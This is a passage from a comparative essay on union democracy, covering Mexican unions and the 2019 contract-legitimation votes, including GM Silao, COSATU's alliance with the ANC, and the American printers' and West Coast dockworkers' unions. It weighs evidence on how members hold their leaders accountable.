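To test this, Murillo studied the main national confederation in each country, along with unions in the car, education, electricity, oil and telephone industries. She observed each of these 18 cases at two points in time, and 32 of the 36 observations fit the theory.

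The telephone workers show the effect of partisan competition, because Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina all privatized their phone companies, and each company had one main union. In Mexico, the union's leader, Francisco Hernández Juárez, faced no serious challenger and was close to Salinas. The union supported privatization and got job security, social benefits and cheap financing to buy nearly 5 percent of the company's shares. Venezuela's union made a similar bargain at first. Then a left-wing party, Causa R, won the union's Caracas branch, and the national leaders turned militant and blocked the company's plans to change working conditions. Argentina's union fought privatization while a dissident faction held the Buenos Aires branch, and cooperated once loyal leaders had won the branch back.

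Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina differed in how many unions their teachers had. Mexico had a single national teachers' union, whose new leader, Elba Esther Gordillo, needed to win over the members after a rank-and-file revolt had brought down her predecessor. When the government moved to hand schools over to the states, she joined forces with the dissidents, and the union won raises and kept national working conditions. Venezuelan teachers had thirteen competing federations, and Argentine teachers had several unions in each province. Teachers in both countries protested a great deal but won little. In Argentina, they accounted for more than a third of all strikes in 1991 and 1992, and the government decentralized the schools anyway.

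Murillo classifies the CTM as a case of subordination. No opposition party threatened its leaders, but it had to compete with other confederations that were also loyal to the PRI. When the CTM protested against wage ceilings, two of these confederations refused to join, and the government publicly rewarded them. Some unions then left the CTM for its rivals. The labor code was the exception because all the PRI confederations were united on it. Similarly, in Argentina, the main confederation split in 1989 into three factions, all loyal to the president's Peronist party. They got little until they reunited in 1992, after which the government made concessions on pensions, union health funds and bargaining law.

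A score of 32 out of 36 overstates the evidence a little, since it counts every union twice and Murillo had to judge for herself what counted as a concession. One of the four misses was the Argentine car workers' union, which fought the opening to imports although its leaders had no rivals to fear. The other three were in Mexico. The leader of the oil workers backed an opposition candidate for president in 1988, and Salinas's government jailed him on a fabricated murder charge. At Ford's Cuautitlán plant, workers elected independent leaders and tried to leave the CTM's national union. The CTM crushed them violently, with the support of the government and the company. In these cases the state's threat to union leaders outweighed anything their members could do.

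### Who could punish the leaders

Burgess built her explanation around that threat. She argues that when a governing party adopts policies that hurt workers, union leaders allied with it face a "loyalty dilemma" and have to betray either the party or their members. She first set out the idea in *Loyalty dilemmas and market reform* (1999), which adapts Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty. Leaders will tend to side with whoever can punish them more severely. Which side can do so depends on labor law, the structure of the labor movement, the party system and how the party fills its posts.

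CTM leaders had much to fear from the PRI but, for the legal reasons above, little to fear from workers. Spain's General Workers' Union (UGT) had been close to the Socialist party since the 1880s, and the Socialists governed from 1982 with policies much like Mexico's. But the party could do little to the UGT's leaders, who had more to fear from workers. Spanish workers elect their workplace representatives whether or not they belong to a union, and a rival federation with communist roots was ready to take the UGT's votes. Nicolás Redondo, the UGT's leader and a Socialist member of parliament, voted against his own government's pension cuts in 1985 and gave up his seat in 1987.

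On December 14, 1988, the UGT joined a general strike against the government, the first since Spain became a democracy. The immediate cause was a plan to let employers hire young people on temporary contracts for less than the minimum wage. The government then withdrew the plan. Commentators called the break between union and party a divorce. Size does not explain the UGT's independence, since only 7.3 percent of Spanish workers outside agriculture belonged to unions in 1985, compared with 31 percent in Mexico in 1991.

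Venezuelan union leaders had reason to fear both sides, and they wavered, calling a general strike in May 1989 and later drawing back. Their party helped them out of the dilemma because it was independent enough of its president to oppose him. Its leaders supported the union's objections for a time, and in 1993 its legislators voted to seek his impeachment. The PRI lacked that independence, so CTM leaders could not fight the reforms with their party's approval.

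These two theories can be combined, since Burgess explains why the CTM held back and Murillo explains why it got so little for doing so. Murillo objects that national institutions can't account for differences within Mexico, where the teachers fought and the telephone workers bargained. The objection is fair, but neither union belonged to the CTM, so the PRI's hold on them may have been looser. A weakness of Burgess's account is that a party rarely punishes leaders who never defy it, so it is hard to tell whether they complied more from fear or from agreement. The oil leader's arrest did at least show the others that they could be punished.

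### The contract votes

The PRI lost the presidency in 2000, but protection contracts survived because they suited both employers and the unions that held them. Twenty years later, the labor ministry (STPS) estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the country's collective contracts were not legitimate.

Much of the pressure for change came from trade negotiations. In an annex to the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the earlier free trade deal, Mexico promised to guarantee workers a real say over their unions and contracts. The treaty could not take effect until Mexico had passed a law to do so. That law took effect in May 2019. It replaced the old labor boards with courts and a new federal registry, required direct, secret elections for union officers and banned the exclusion clause. A union that wants a new contract now has to show support from 30 percent of the workers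 and then win a ratification vote. Several established unions challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld the articles it ruled on.

The law also required a secret vote on every existing contract within four years. If a majority voted no, or the union held no vote, the contract ended. The employer still had to keep any wages and benefits from the contract that were better than the legal minimum, so in principle workers could reject a bad union without losing what they had.

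The union holding the contract organized the vote, which was the weak point of the process. It chose the date and made the arrangements, and it could hire a notary to observe in place of a government inspector. By March 2022, according to the Independent Mexico Labor Expert Board, notaries had verified 22 percent of the votes with no official taking part. Workers reported being threatened with the loss of their benefits or jobs if they rejected a contract. Of the 287 complaints they filed online in the year to April 2022, the ministry resolved 14 and did not proceed with 214, saying that these lacked information or fell outside the rules.

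Officials began with about 550,000 contracts on file and cut these to 139,000 by removing duplicates, inactive agreements and temporary ones such as those for construction jobs. According to STPS's *En 3 años, el Centro Federal Laboral atendió más de 400 mil* (2023), workers approved 30,526 contracts and rejected 663, or about one in fifty of those put to a vote. More than 108,000 others ended because nobody put them to a vote. The reform therefore ended more than three-quarters of the contracts, almost entirely because unions let them lapse.

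The established unions kept most of the contracts that workers approved. In *El fortalecimiento de la democracia sindical con la legitimación de contratos colectivos*, González Montes and Serna (2024) found from official records that the CTM and one of its old rivals, the CROC, held 60 percent of the approved contracts. These covered 2.4 million people, half of all the workers under approved contracts. Turnout averaged 80 percent, and 90 percent of votes were in favor. The United Nations Development Programme published the study with the CTM's research institute. In a foreword, the CTM's general secretary, Carlos Aceves del Olmo, also a senator, described the votes as a chance to confirm the "living democracy" of the unions.

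The CTM's involvement is a reason to doubt that interpretation, but not the numbers, which come from public records. Some of the approval was surely sincere. The contracts included those of large national unions, such as the oil and social security workers, and many of their members had benefits worth keeping. Nearly a quarter of the approved contracts covered fewer than ten people, and almost everyone in those groups voted yes. That could mean that small groups agree more easily, as González Montes and Serna suggest, or that nobody in such a small group felt safe voting no. An activist interviewed by the Mexico Solidarity Project said that most of the votes were "simulated" and that the old guard still controlled most unions.

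The ballot also limited workers to approving or rejecting their contract. They could not use it to ask for a different union, and usually no other union was there to offer a better contract.

### General Motors at Silao

Few workplaces show what happened when someone other than the union ran the vote. The best documented is a General Motors pickup truck plant in Silao, Guanajuato, with about 6,000 workers. A CTM union led by Tereso Medina, a PRI member of Congress, held the contract.

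The union held its vote in April 2021. According to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Rapid Response Labour Mechanism Complaint* (2023), workers reported being told beforehand that the factory would close if they voted no. After the first day of voting, labor inspectors found destroyed ballots in the union's office, and the union refused to hand over its record of the results. The ministry halted the vote, annulled it on May 11 and ordered a new one within 30 days.

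The next day the U.S. government opened the first case under the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which lets one country act against a single factory in another. It asked Mexico to investigate whether the workers were being denied their rights. It also suspended the final settlement of customs accounts for vehicles from Silao, so it could charge higher tariffs on them later. General Motors said it did not believe it had been involved in the violations and hired an outside firm to investigate. But the threatened tariffs would apply to its trucks, which gave the company a strong reason to want a fair vote.

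The union ignored the 30-day deadline. In June, members of the dissident group Generando Movimiento reported that police had arrested them for handing out leaflets. The ministry then warned the union that it would lose the contract unless it held a vote by August 20, and in July the two governments agreed on how to run it. This time the ministry prepared and guarded the ballots, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *GM Silao workers reject protection contract*. Observers from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, entered the plant 15 working days before the vote. Mexico's electoral institute also sent observers, and workers had a hotline for complaints.

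On August 17 and 18, workers rejected the contract by 3,214 votes to 2,623. The dissidents founded an independent union, SINTTIA, which ran against three other unions in February 2022 for the right to represent the plant. Before the vote, its general secretary, Alejandra Morales, and her family received death threats. SINTTIA won with 4,192 of 5,478 votes, while a union affiliated with the CTM got 247. In May, members ratified a new contract with an 8.5 percent raise, reportedly the highest in the Mexican car industry at the time.

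The gap between the two votes helps interpret the national figures. More than 2,600 people at Silao voted to keep the CTM's contract, but six months later, when workers could choose between unions, hardly anyone voted for a CTM union. Some may have switched to the likely winner, and the old union was not on the second ballot. Still, many of them had probably voted in August to keep their benefits, and the same may well be true of workers elsewhere who approved a contract and never got a second vote.

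Silao already had an organized opposition, so its vote is a poor guide to how often other workers would have voted no. It is better evidence of how much effort a fair vote can take. The expert board noted that many observers thought the result would have been impossible without the new law, the treaty and close oversight by both governments. Even with that oversight, the authorities accepted the signatures that unions needed to get on the February ballot without checking them. Each union was supposed to have signatures from about 2,000 workers, yet the three losers got 932, 247 and 18 votes.

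Washington could not do this everywhere, either. American authorities had accepted 45 rapid-response complaints by the end of 2025, according to Maquila Solidarity Network (2026), while Mexican workers had voted on more than 31,000 contracts. American unions wanted higher wages in Mexico partly because low wages there drew factory jobs south, so in this case their interests matched those of the workers at Silao. Mexican workers whose employers exported nothing to the United States had much less reason to expect help.

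In February 2024, SINTTIA held a closely contested leadership election of its own. Morales's slate won with 1,662 votes, against 1,611 for a slate led by another SINTTIA officer and 370 for a third, according to WSWS (2024), a socialist site hostile to most established unions. The site also reported that only 3,700 of about 9,000 workers at three companies had voted, and that some at Silao complained they had been kept from voting or had not heard about the election. Those complaints deserve an answer, but the 51-vote margin suggests that SINTTIA's members can realistically replace its leaders.

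## South African unions in alliance with the African National Congress

The Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) was a strong organization before it had an ally in government. Its unions developed under apartheid, the system of white rule that ended in 1994. Unlike the CTM in Mexico, they did not receive members or legal privileges from a governing party.

Members of these unions had unusual control over the people who spoke for them. In each workplace they elected shop stewards, colleagues who dealt with management on their behalf. Before negotiating, a steward needed instructions from the members, known as a mandate, and had to report back afterward. Members could recall a steward who ignored them. Workers also held a majority on the unions' governing committees and had a say in hiring paid officials.

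*The "hollowing-out" of trade union democracy in COSATU?* (Hirschsohn, 2011) traces this system to the activists who revived Black workers' unions in the 1970s. They thought unions in the 1950s had put the demands of their alliance with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, ahead of organizing workplaces. They borrowed ideas from British shop stewards. They also expected repression, and a union with many local leaders was harder to break. Unions bargained company by company, so members could follow the negotiations.

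The sociologist Johann Maree, in a chapter of Buhlungu and Tshoaedi's *COSATU's Contested Legacy* (2012), argues that these unions reversed the sequence Michels described. University-educated intellectuals dominated the unions at first, then deliberately built structures that let workers control them. The unions' small size helped, as they averaged 2,300 members in 1979. After COSATU formed in 1985, its unions merged into much larger ones. Members still elected their stewards directly, but elected representatives chose the regional and national leaders.

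### An alliance with nothing in writing

In 1990 the government lifted its ban on the ANC and the South African Communist Party (SACP), and COSATU entered an alliance with both. The three never signed a document setting out the alliance's terms. Many people held office in two or all three of the organizations.

Unionists argued at the time about whether their leaders should also hold party posts. One critic, Zikalala, warned in 1991 that a union whose leaders did so would be afraid to criticize the party. Jeremy Cronin, a prominent figure in the alliance, replied that people of every class were joining the ANC, and that it would drift away from workers unless union leaders were inside it.

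Before the 1994 election, COSATU considered seeking a pact that would bind the ANC to agreed policies. In talks with the ANC, the idea came to seem too adversarial for comrades, and COSATU dropped it. Instead, it sent 20 of its leaders to Parliament on the ANC's list. Jay Naidoo, its departing general secretary, promised that they would "carry forward the work of COSATU."

They had little freedom to do so. South Africans voted for party lists, so the ANC decided who could stand again, and its members of parliament had to follow the party line. COSATU members could recall a shop steward but had no way to recall Naidoo. In a survey before the election, 59 percent of members wanted the power to recall their representatives in Parliament, according to Green Left's *Workers demand accountable, pro-worker government*.

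### What COSATU won and lost on economic policy

The alliance benefited the unions at first. The ANC took its 1994 election program, a plan for public investment in housing, services and jobs, largely from COSATU. A new council called NEDLAC brought government, business, unions and community groups together to negotiate economic and labor policy. COSATU used NEDLAC to strongly influence the labor laws of 1995 to 1998, which covered bargaining rights, basic working conditions and discrimination.

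In 1996 the government announced GEAR, a new economic strategy to attract investment by cutting the budget deficit, opening trade and selling state assets. Officials and consultants had written it for the finance ministry without involving COSATU, NEDLAC or even the ANC's own structures. President Nelson Mandela said the allies would agree on some matters and compromise on others, but where they could do neither, the government would go ahead with its policy.

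COSATU called strikes and protests against the results, which the CTM never did under Salinas. In 2007 COSATU helped Jacob Zuma defeat President Thabo Mbeki for the leadership of the ANC, hoping for policies better for workers. By 2010 its leaders were complaining that Zuma's budgets had changed little. Zwelinzima Vavi, the general secretary, said workers would never again agree to be "voting cattle." When he also attacked corruption in the ANC, the party decided to discipline him. COSATU replied that no other organization could punish its leaders for doing its work, and the ANC dropped the matter.

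COSATU repeatedly opposed the ANC in public over issues that mattered to both, which is good evidence against calling it captured in these years. But it kept campaigning for the ANC at every election, so the government could ignore its objections with few consequences. Frans Baleni, head of the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), complained in 2010 that the ANC took the unions seriously before elections and stopped afterward.

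### Where the leaders went

Sakhela Buhlungu, a sociologist who had worked for the unions, wrote a 2010 book on COSATU called *A Paradox of Victory*. He argues that democracy gave the unions political influence and legal rights but weakened the organization that had won them, partly because so many experienced people left.

Some unionists became ministers, provincial leaders or councillors. Others went into business, including Marcel Golding of the mineworkers and Johnny Copelyn of the clothing workers, who grew rich through their unions' investment companies. Southall and Webster, two researchers who worked on the COSATU surveys, concluded that the unionists in Parliament soon lost their ties to labor and brought COSATU little in return. In 2009 the ANC's secretary-general, Gwede Mantashe, a former head of the NUM, asked COSATU to give the party time and space to keep its promises.

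For shop stewards, union office became a route into management. In the mid-1990s Enoch Godongwana, then general secretary of the metalworkers' union NUMSA and later the ANC's finance minister, complained bitterly about stewards leaving for management jobs. Between 2004 and 2008 the share of members who knew of a steward promoted at their workplace rose from 37 to 52 percent.

Most members did not share his complaint. In 2008, 63 percent of members and 74 percent of stewards found these promotions acceptable. Apartheid had kept Black workers out of most supervisory jobs, so members may have seen promotion as part of what they had fought for. But a steward who hopes for a promotion has a reason to avoid annoying the manager who can grant it.

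Large employers, including mining companies, also paid some stewards to do union work full time. This gave members a representative with time for their grievances. But a full-time steward on a mine no longer worked underground, often earned more than the people who had elected him, and could lose both advantages at the next election. Buhlungu and Tshoaedi describe leaders who kept their supporters with cellphones, vehicles and promises of jobs. Michels had seen the same fear of returning to manual work among SPD officials, though in South Africa the employer often paid the salary.

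### What members told the surveys

COSATU's members are among the few groups in this literature whom researchers asked the same questions over many years. A team from several universities interviewed 643 members before the 1994 election and about as many in 1998, 2004 and 2008. The interviewers visited workplaces in five provinces and aimed to question ten people at each. In 2008, the target was eight ordinary members and two stewards.

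| Percentage of members who | 1994 | 1998 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said a steward may do only what members say | 72 | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| said a steward must consult members every time | 76 | 59 | 63 | 54 |
| knew of workers removing a steward at their workplace | 31 | 36 | 27 | 35 |
| thought the alliance the best way to serve workers in Parliament | 83 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| intended to vote for the ANC | 75 | 74 | 73 | 57 |

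The sample has weaknesses. Hirschsohn says that researchers drew the ten names at random, but two of the project's organizers report that in 2008 the shop stewards decided who came to the interviews. The stewards may have picked people who thought well of them. Women made up 37 percent of those interviewed that year but an estimated 48 percent of COSATU's members.

Some of the apparent decline in strict mandates also comes from a change in the questionnaire. In 1994 it did not offer the middle answer, that a steward has some discretion within a broad mandate. From 1998, when that answer was available, the share choosing the strictest answer fell only from 50 to 46 percent. The share who would let stewards act as they saw fit also fell, from 30 to 19 percent. In every survey, more than nine in ten members said workers should be able to remove a steward who did not do what they wanted, and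 about a third knew of a case where workers had done so. Workers' control over stewards therefore seems to have survived quite well.

Participation held up less well. The share of ordinary members who went to a union meeting every week fell from 37 percent in 1998 to 17 percent in 2008, although about two-thirds still went at least monthly.

Members heard much less about what their national leaders were doing. In 1998, 29 percent of the sample had attended a meeting that included a report on the policy council, NEDLAC. By 2008 only 13 percent had, and about one in six could say what NEDLAC was. Maree concludes that COSATU combined democracy in the workplace with oligarchy at the top. Hirschsohn is more cautious, partly because NEDLAC had fewer laws to discuss by 2008 and partly because most members still supported the alliance.

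The drop in intended ANC votes in 2008 is hard to interpret because the party was splitting at the time and almost a quarter of members would not say how they would vote. Those circumstances do less to explain the slow decline in support for the alliance, but the members who gave up on it did not agree on a replacement. Only 3 percent in 2008 wanted workers to form their own party, while 21 percent wanted COSATU to align with no party at all. In the same survey, 60 percent agreed that workers could not rely on political parties to protect their interests. Maree doubts that COSATU ever gave its members a choice about the alliance.

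The membership had also changed as teachers, nurses and other public employees joined. Unskilled and semi-skilled workers fell from 60 percent of the sample in 1994 to 22 percent in 2008. By 2008 more than nine in ten members had permanent jobs. COSATU claimed to speak for the whole working class, but most unemployed and casual workers did not belong to it.

### Marikana and the rival miners' union

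In August 2012 rock drill operators at Lonmin's platinum mine in Marikana went on strike for 12,500 rand a month. They did some of the hardest work underground, and many were migrants with little schooling. They bypassed the NUM, COSATU's union on the mine, and demanded to negotiate directly with management. The NUM had signed a wage agreement that still had a year to run, and it urged them to go back to work.

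On August 11 NUM members shot and wounded two strikers who were marching to the union's office. Ten people died over the next few days, including strikers, police officers and security guards. On August 16 the police shot dead 34 strikers.

Cyril Ramaphosa, the NUM's first general secretary, was by then a senior ANC politician and a director and shareholder of Lonmin. The day before the shootings, he had pressed ministers to treat the strike as a criminal matter. An official inquiry rejected the accusation that he was responsible for the killings, and he became president of South Africa in 2018. Many miners still saw his career as proof that their union's leaders had changed sides.

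The NUM had a reasonable case for honoring an agreement it had signed. But the strikers went back to work in September with raises of 11 to 22 percent, and many then joined the Association of Mineworkers and Construction Union (AMCU), which Joseph Mathunjwa had founded after falling out with the NUM. AMCU had gained its first foothold at Lonmin in 2011, after the NUM suspended a popular branch leader and workers struck in his support. By 2013 it was the majority union there. South African law lets an employer and a majority union set the membership a rival needs for certain workplace rights, and this rule, which had previously protected the NUM, now helped to exclude it.

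### The metalworkers' expulsion

NUMSA first tried to change COSATU from inside. In December 2013, NUMSA's congress voted not to support the ANC in the next election and called on COSATU to leave the alliance. These opinions had substantial support in the unions. *Meet new shop stewards* (South African Labour Bulletin, 2013) reported a survey in which 67 percent of stewards wanted to nationalize the economy, which the ANC had no plans to do.

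NUMSA's allies had already asked for a special COSATU congress, as COSATU's constitution entitled them to do. COSATU's president, Sdumo Dlamini, who supported Zuma, did not convene one until July 2015. By then the opposition had lost its main leaders. In November 2014 COSATU's executive had voted 33 to 24 to expel NUMSA, its largest union, with more than 300,000 members. The executive charged it with defying COSATU's policy on the ANC and recruiting in other unions' industries. The recruiting did break the rules, but expelling NUMSA before the congress kept its delegates from voting on the alliance.

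In March 2015 the executive expelled Vavi too. He had sided with NUMSA and stayed away from meetings, but he also faced misconduct charges, so politics was not the only ground. He had a strong claim to speak for members. When the 2008 survey asked which leader best represented workers' interests, 40 percent of those who answered named Vavi and 19 percent named Zuma.

In April 2017 NUMSA and other unions launched the South African Federation of Trade Unions (SAFTU), which claimed about 700,000 members and promised independence from all political parties. Vavi became its general secretary.

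### Did leaving help?

The platinum miners offer the strongest evidence that workers gained by switching unions. The Association of Mineworkers and Construction Union (AMCU) took up the demand that the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) had refused to support, and in 2014 it led a five-month strike that won the lowest-paid workers raises of about 1,000 rand a month. The strike also cost miners roughly 10 billion rand in wages, which the raises took years to make up. Members of both unions were murdered during the struggle for control of the mines, so not everyone who switched did so freely.

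AMCU did not restore the old system of worker control either. Mathunjwa has led it since its founding, and in 2019 the government's registrar of unions threatened to cancel its registration because it had held no national congress since 2013. The miners' new leaders listened to them, unlike the old ones, but were not much easier to remove.

For the metalworkers the result was more mixed. NUMSA could now oppose the government freely, but the unions most hostile to the alliance were no longer in COSATU to argue against it, which is the danger Hirschman saw in exit. The two federations also could not easily bargain together, a problem Murillo describes in her work on competing unions. COSATU used its access to negotiate South Africa's first national minimum wage, set at 20 rand an hour from 2019, which benefited millions of badly paid workers, most of them outside any union. SAFTU, which was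 freer to criticise the deal, held a strike against the wage because it was too low.

NUMSA had less success in politics. Afrobarometer, a survey organization, had found a surprising amount of public support for a new workers' party, but the one NUMSA backed received fewer than 25,000 votes in the 2019 election, far fewer than the union had members. Members may have followed NUMSA out of COSATU because they trusted it as a union, without wanting its advice on how to vote.

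COSATU was still the largest federation and still allied with the ANC at the start of 2026, but the ANC had less to offer. It had lost its majority in 2024, winning 40 percent of the vote, and formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, a pro-business party COSATU had long opposed. In December 2024 the SACP decided to run its own candidates in the next local elections, which made COSATU's two allies competitors. Choosing between them is awkward for the shop stewards who run COSATU's unions day to day. In the 2008 survey, 40 percent of shop stewards said they belonged to the SACP, and 67 percent said they would vote for the ANC.

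## American printers and dockworkers: unions where leaders could lose

In the early 1950s the American sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied a union that seemed to be an exception to Michels's iron law. The International Typographical Union (ITU) had about 100,000 members, who set type for newspapers and print shops. They elected their national officers directly, and two permanent parties ran rival candidates. *Union Democracy* (1956) called the ITU the only American union in which organized parties regularly competed for the top posts.

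Sitting presidents did lose elections. Charles Howard lost the presidency in 1924, won it back in 1926 and lost it again in 1938. Few other unions had a record like this. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) cites a comparison of American and British unions by Edelstein and Warner, who found that incumbents rarely lost.

A permanent party within a union gives challengers much of what Michels thought only incumbents had. It has supporters in many cities, people who know how the union works, and a reason to publicize the officers' mistakes. It also survives a defeat, whereas a lone challenger who loses usually goes back to work, and the next one has to start from nothing.

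### What made the printers different

Lipset and his colleagues interviewed several hundred of the New York local's roughly 10,000 members and recorded what kind of shop each man worked in. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at the book, Lipset explained that this let them show how people with similar personal traits behaved differently in different surroundings.

They traced the union's democracy to several conditions, which the law professor Catherine Fisk summarizes in *Workplace Democracy and Democratic Worker Organizations* (2016). Printers earned good wages and took pride in their trade, so an officer who lost an election had a decent job to go back to. Officials also earned little more than members, so losing office meant only a small pay cut. They therefore had far less to lose than the SPD officials who dreaded returning to the workbench.

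The printers' locals ran many of their own affairs, so ambitious members could become known without the national leaders' help. Printers also spent a lot of time together, because their working hours left them free to talk and off-duty men gathered at the union's headquarters. They were well educated, and the union took up broad political questions as well as pay, which gave members more to argue about. Relations with employers were also fairly stable, and leaders can less easily treat criticism as disloyalty when their union's survival is not at stake.

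A study of one union can't show which of these conditions are necessary. Comparing the printers with West Coast dockworkers helps narrow the list, because the dockworkers had only some of the printers' advantages.

### The West Coast dockworkers

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) grew out of a 1934 strike in which six strikers died. Before the strike, dockworkers had to plead for each day's work and often bribe the man doing the hiring. Afterward, the union controlled a hiring hall where jobs were shared out, and men talked politics while they waited there. Harry Bridges, the strikers' chief negotiator, became the union's first president in 1937 and stayed until 1977.

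Few longshoremen had much education, and their union never had permanent parties, so it seems members can control their leaders without either. But like the printers, the longshoremen had incomes similar to one another's, independent locals and friends who did the same work.

The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, also has strong rules for holding leaders accountable. Convention delegates nominate the national officers, but members elect them by secret ballot, according to the union's *How the Union Works* (2010). Members vote on contracts and strikes, and 15 percent of them can force a vote on recalling an officer. The constitution keeps officers' pay in line with members' earnings. Officers who lose an election customarily go back to the docks, as president Brian McWilliams did after his defeat in 2000.

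*In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares the ILWU and the Australian dockworkers' union with two unions whose leaders took much more for themselves, the Teamsters and the East Coast dockworkers. The Teamsters, who had a long history of corruption, limited their president's salary to $225,000 at their 1991 convention, but the limit rose with the cost of living. President James P. Hoffa later received $367,864 in one year, including a $60,000 housing allowance, and 41 officials had salaries above $200,000, according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union's *Annual $150,000 Club Report*. The group opposed Hoffa but took its figures from the union's finances. High pay gives a leader a stronger reason to avoid losing and his appointees a stronger reason to help him, though it doesn't prove that he serves members badly.

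ILWU members overruled Bridges on policy, even though he had an opponent in only two of his nineteen elections. A count of defeated incumbents would miss this and make him look as entrenched as a Teamster president. In 1950 he wanted the union to stay in the World Federation of Trade Unions, a left-wing international body in which he held a post. Letters and resolutions against staying poured in, and his home local in San Francisco demanded that he withdraw from the federation or resign. Elected delegates then voted 63 to 9 to leave. Members also refused to follow him in opposing the Korean War.

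Levi and colleagues examined fifteen such issues, which they chose because members had clashed with leaders or leaders had clashed with each other. The cases show that members could win, but not how often they did. The researchers clearly admire the union, and a center named after Bridges helped pay for their work, but bias would not easily account for votes like the one in 1950.

Serious contests for the presidency became normal only in the 1990s. Bridges had helped open the office to others in 1975, when he backed a compulsory retirement rule that applied to himself. One biographer thought he really wanted to stop the union's secretary-treasurer, Louis Goldblatt, from succeeding him.

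### What members would do for strangers

ILWU members have repeatedly stopped work for causes that had little to do with their own pay. In 1938 they refused to load scrap iron for Japan until federal courts ordered them to. They closed ports twice in 1999, once to protest a death sentence and once during the demonstrations against the World Trade Organization in Seattle.

Ahlquist and Levi connect this activism to members' control over their leaders. Dockworkers who know they can reject a contract or remove an officer have less reason to suspect that a political campaign is for the leaders' benefit, so they may be willing to give up a day's pay for it.

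Ahlquist and Levi surveyed ordinary members to find out whether they shared the union's politics, and compared them with similar people outside the union. Although dockworkers' jobs depend on trade, members had less confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement than the outsiders did. Belonging to the union may have changed their minds, or people with such views may have been more likely to seek work on the docks. In either case, union leaders who criticized trade deals held views similar to their members'.

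The political strikes are harder to interpret, because members may have meant them both to support a cause and to put pressure on employers. The strikes had little connection with the timing of contract negotiations until the long strike of 1971 and 1972, but were closely related to it afterward. Closing a port for a political cause also reminds employers that the union can close it over wages.

### Selling the work rules

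In the 1950s the dockworkers had to decide what to do about machines. Since the 1930s they had limited how much cargo went into each sling and set a minimum number of men to work a ship. In many gangs, half the men worked while the other half rested. Employers complained that they were paying men they didn't need, while longshoremen thought the rules kept a dangerous job bearable. Bridges came to believe that mechanization was inevitable, and he set out to get as much as he could from employers in exchange for giving up the rules.

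The resulting agreement with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, let employers change working methods, bring in labor-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. The association has published the full text as *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). The basic gang for general cargo fell to nine, including the gang boss, with extra men for cargo that had to be moved by hand. If the union objected to an order, members had to keep working during the grievance procedure unless there was a real danger to health or safety.

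In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. The money would guarantee fully registered longshoremen and clerks an income equal to 35 hours' pay a week if the changes, rather than a fall in trade, left them short of work. It would also let men retire at 65, after 25 years' service, with about $7,900 in addition to their pensions.

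The employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day that a local stopped work illegally or defied an arbitrator's ruling. This made the union depend on them somewhat as it would on a patron, because officers now had to restrain members to protect the fund. Officers had already begun to do this during the 1960 talks. When Los Angeles longshoremen refused to work a container ship with a reduced gang, the union's coast committee warned local officers that the refusal was putting the negotiations at risk. The historian Seonghee Lim describes the episode in *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen* (2015).

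Members ratified the agreement by 7,882 votes to 3,695. San Francisco, where Bridges had many supporters, voted 2,516 to 408 in favor, but Los Angeles voted 1,864 to 1,065 against. The president of the Los Angeles local complained that shipping companies would save $50 million a year and pay the union only $5 million. He may have overestimated the savings. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts them at about $200 million from 1960 to 1966, which is still nearly seven times the size of the fund.

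Age helps explain the vote. The average longshoreman was about 50 in 1958, and only a fifth were under 40. Some of the younger men called the deal "an old man's contract."

Work on the docks sped up before most of the machines arrived. Lim argues that employers first raised productivity with heavier loads, smaller gangs and a faster pace. The accident rate on the West Coast docks rose by 20 percent in the first year of the agreement, according to Weir's *B Men and Automation* (1967).

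Members who disliked the agreement's results could vote against renewing it, and in 1966, 42 percent of those voting did. In 1971 members authorized a strike by 9,317 votes to 343, according to Imbagliazzo's *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*. They struck for 134 days, against Bridges's advice according to Levi and colleagues, but failed to get the terms they wanted.

### The men without a vote

Willie Jenkins Jr. was 22 when he heard in 1958 that the San Francisco docks were hiring. His father was a full member, or "A man," of the union local. Jenkins became one of 743 "B men," a new class of longshoremen who took the jobs left after the A men had chosen theirs. He expected to become an A man before long, as earlier recruits had.

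About 60 percent of the new B men in San Francisco were young and Black. The local had unusually many Black members, and many Black families saw the docks as a good place to work. But the union and the employers had created the B class to supply labor during the change to machines, when they expected to need fewer permanent workers. B men had to be available for work on 70 percent of days, even when there was none. The union's top officers and the employers had informally agreed to freeze the B men's promotion, and the B men did not learn of the delay until 1961.

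Most of the work that the 1960 agreement sped up was in the ships' holds, and the B men did much of it. Neither the B men, who numbered about 2,000 along the coast, nor the casuals, about 10,000 day laborers, could vote on the agreement. The fund covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, so both groups would help produce the employers' savings without receiving a share.

Even if every B man had voted against the agreement, it would have passed by about 2,200 votes. But their exclusion mattered before the vote, because negotiators who needed their votes would have had a reason to offer them money from the fund or a date for promotion.

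In 1963 Jenkins and 81 other B men in San Francisco lost their registration, and with it their jobs. Stan Weir, one of them, wrote that more than 80 percent were Black, and that the union and the employers tried them in secret without revealing the charges. The men formed a committee and fought for eighteen years to get their jobs back. Weir had a stake in the dispute, and Lim, who relied heavily on the men's testimony, also sides with them. But nobody disputes that the dismissed men could not vote against the officers responsible.

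Supporters of the agreement can fairly say that it protected more people from automation than most unions did. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that containers eventually cut the labor needed on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. According to the same passage, which the site credits to the photographer Otto Hagel and to Goldblatt, the negotiators took care of the longshoremen then working but "didn't have all the answers for the future."

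### The New York printers' agreement

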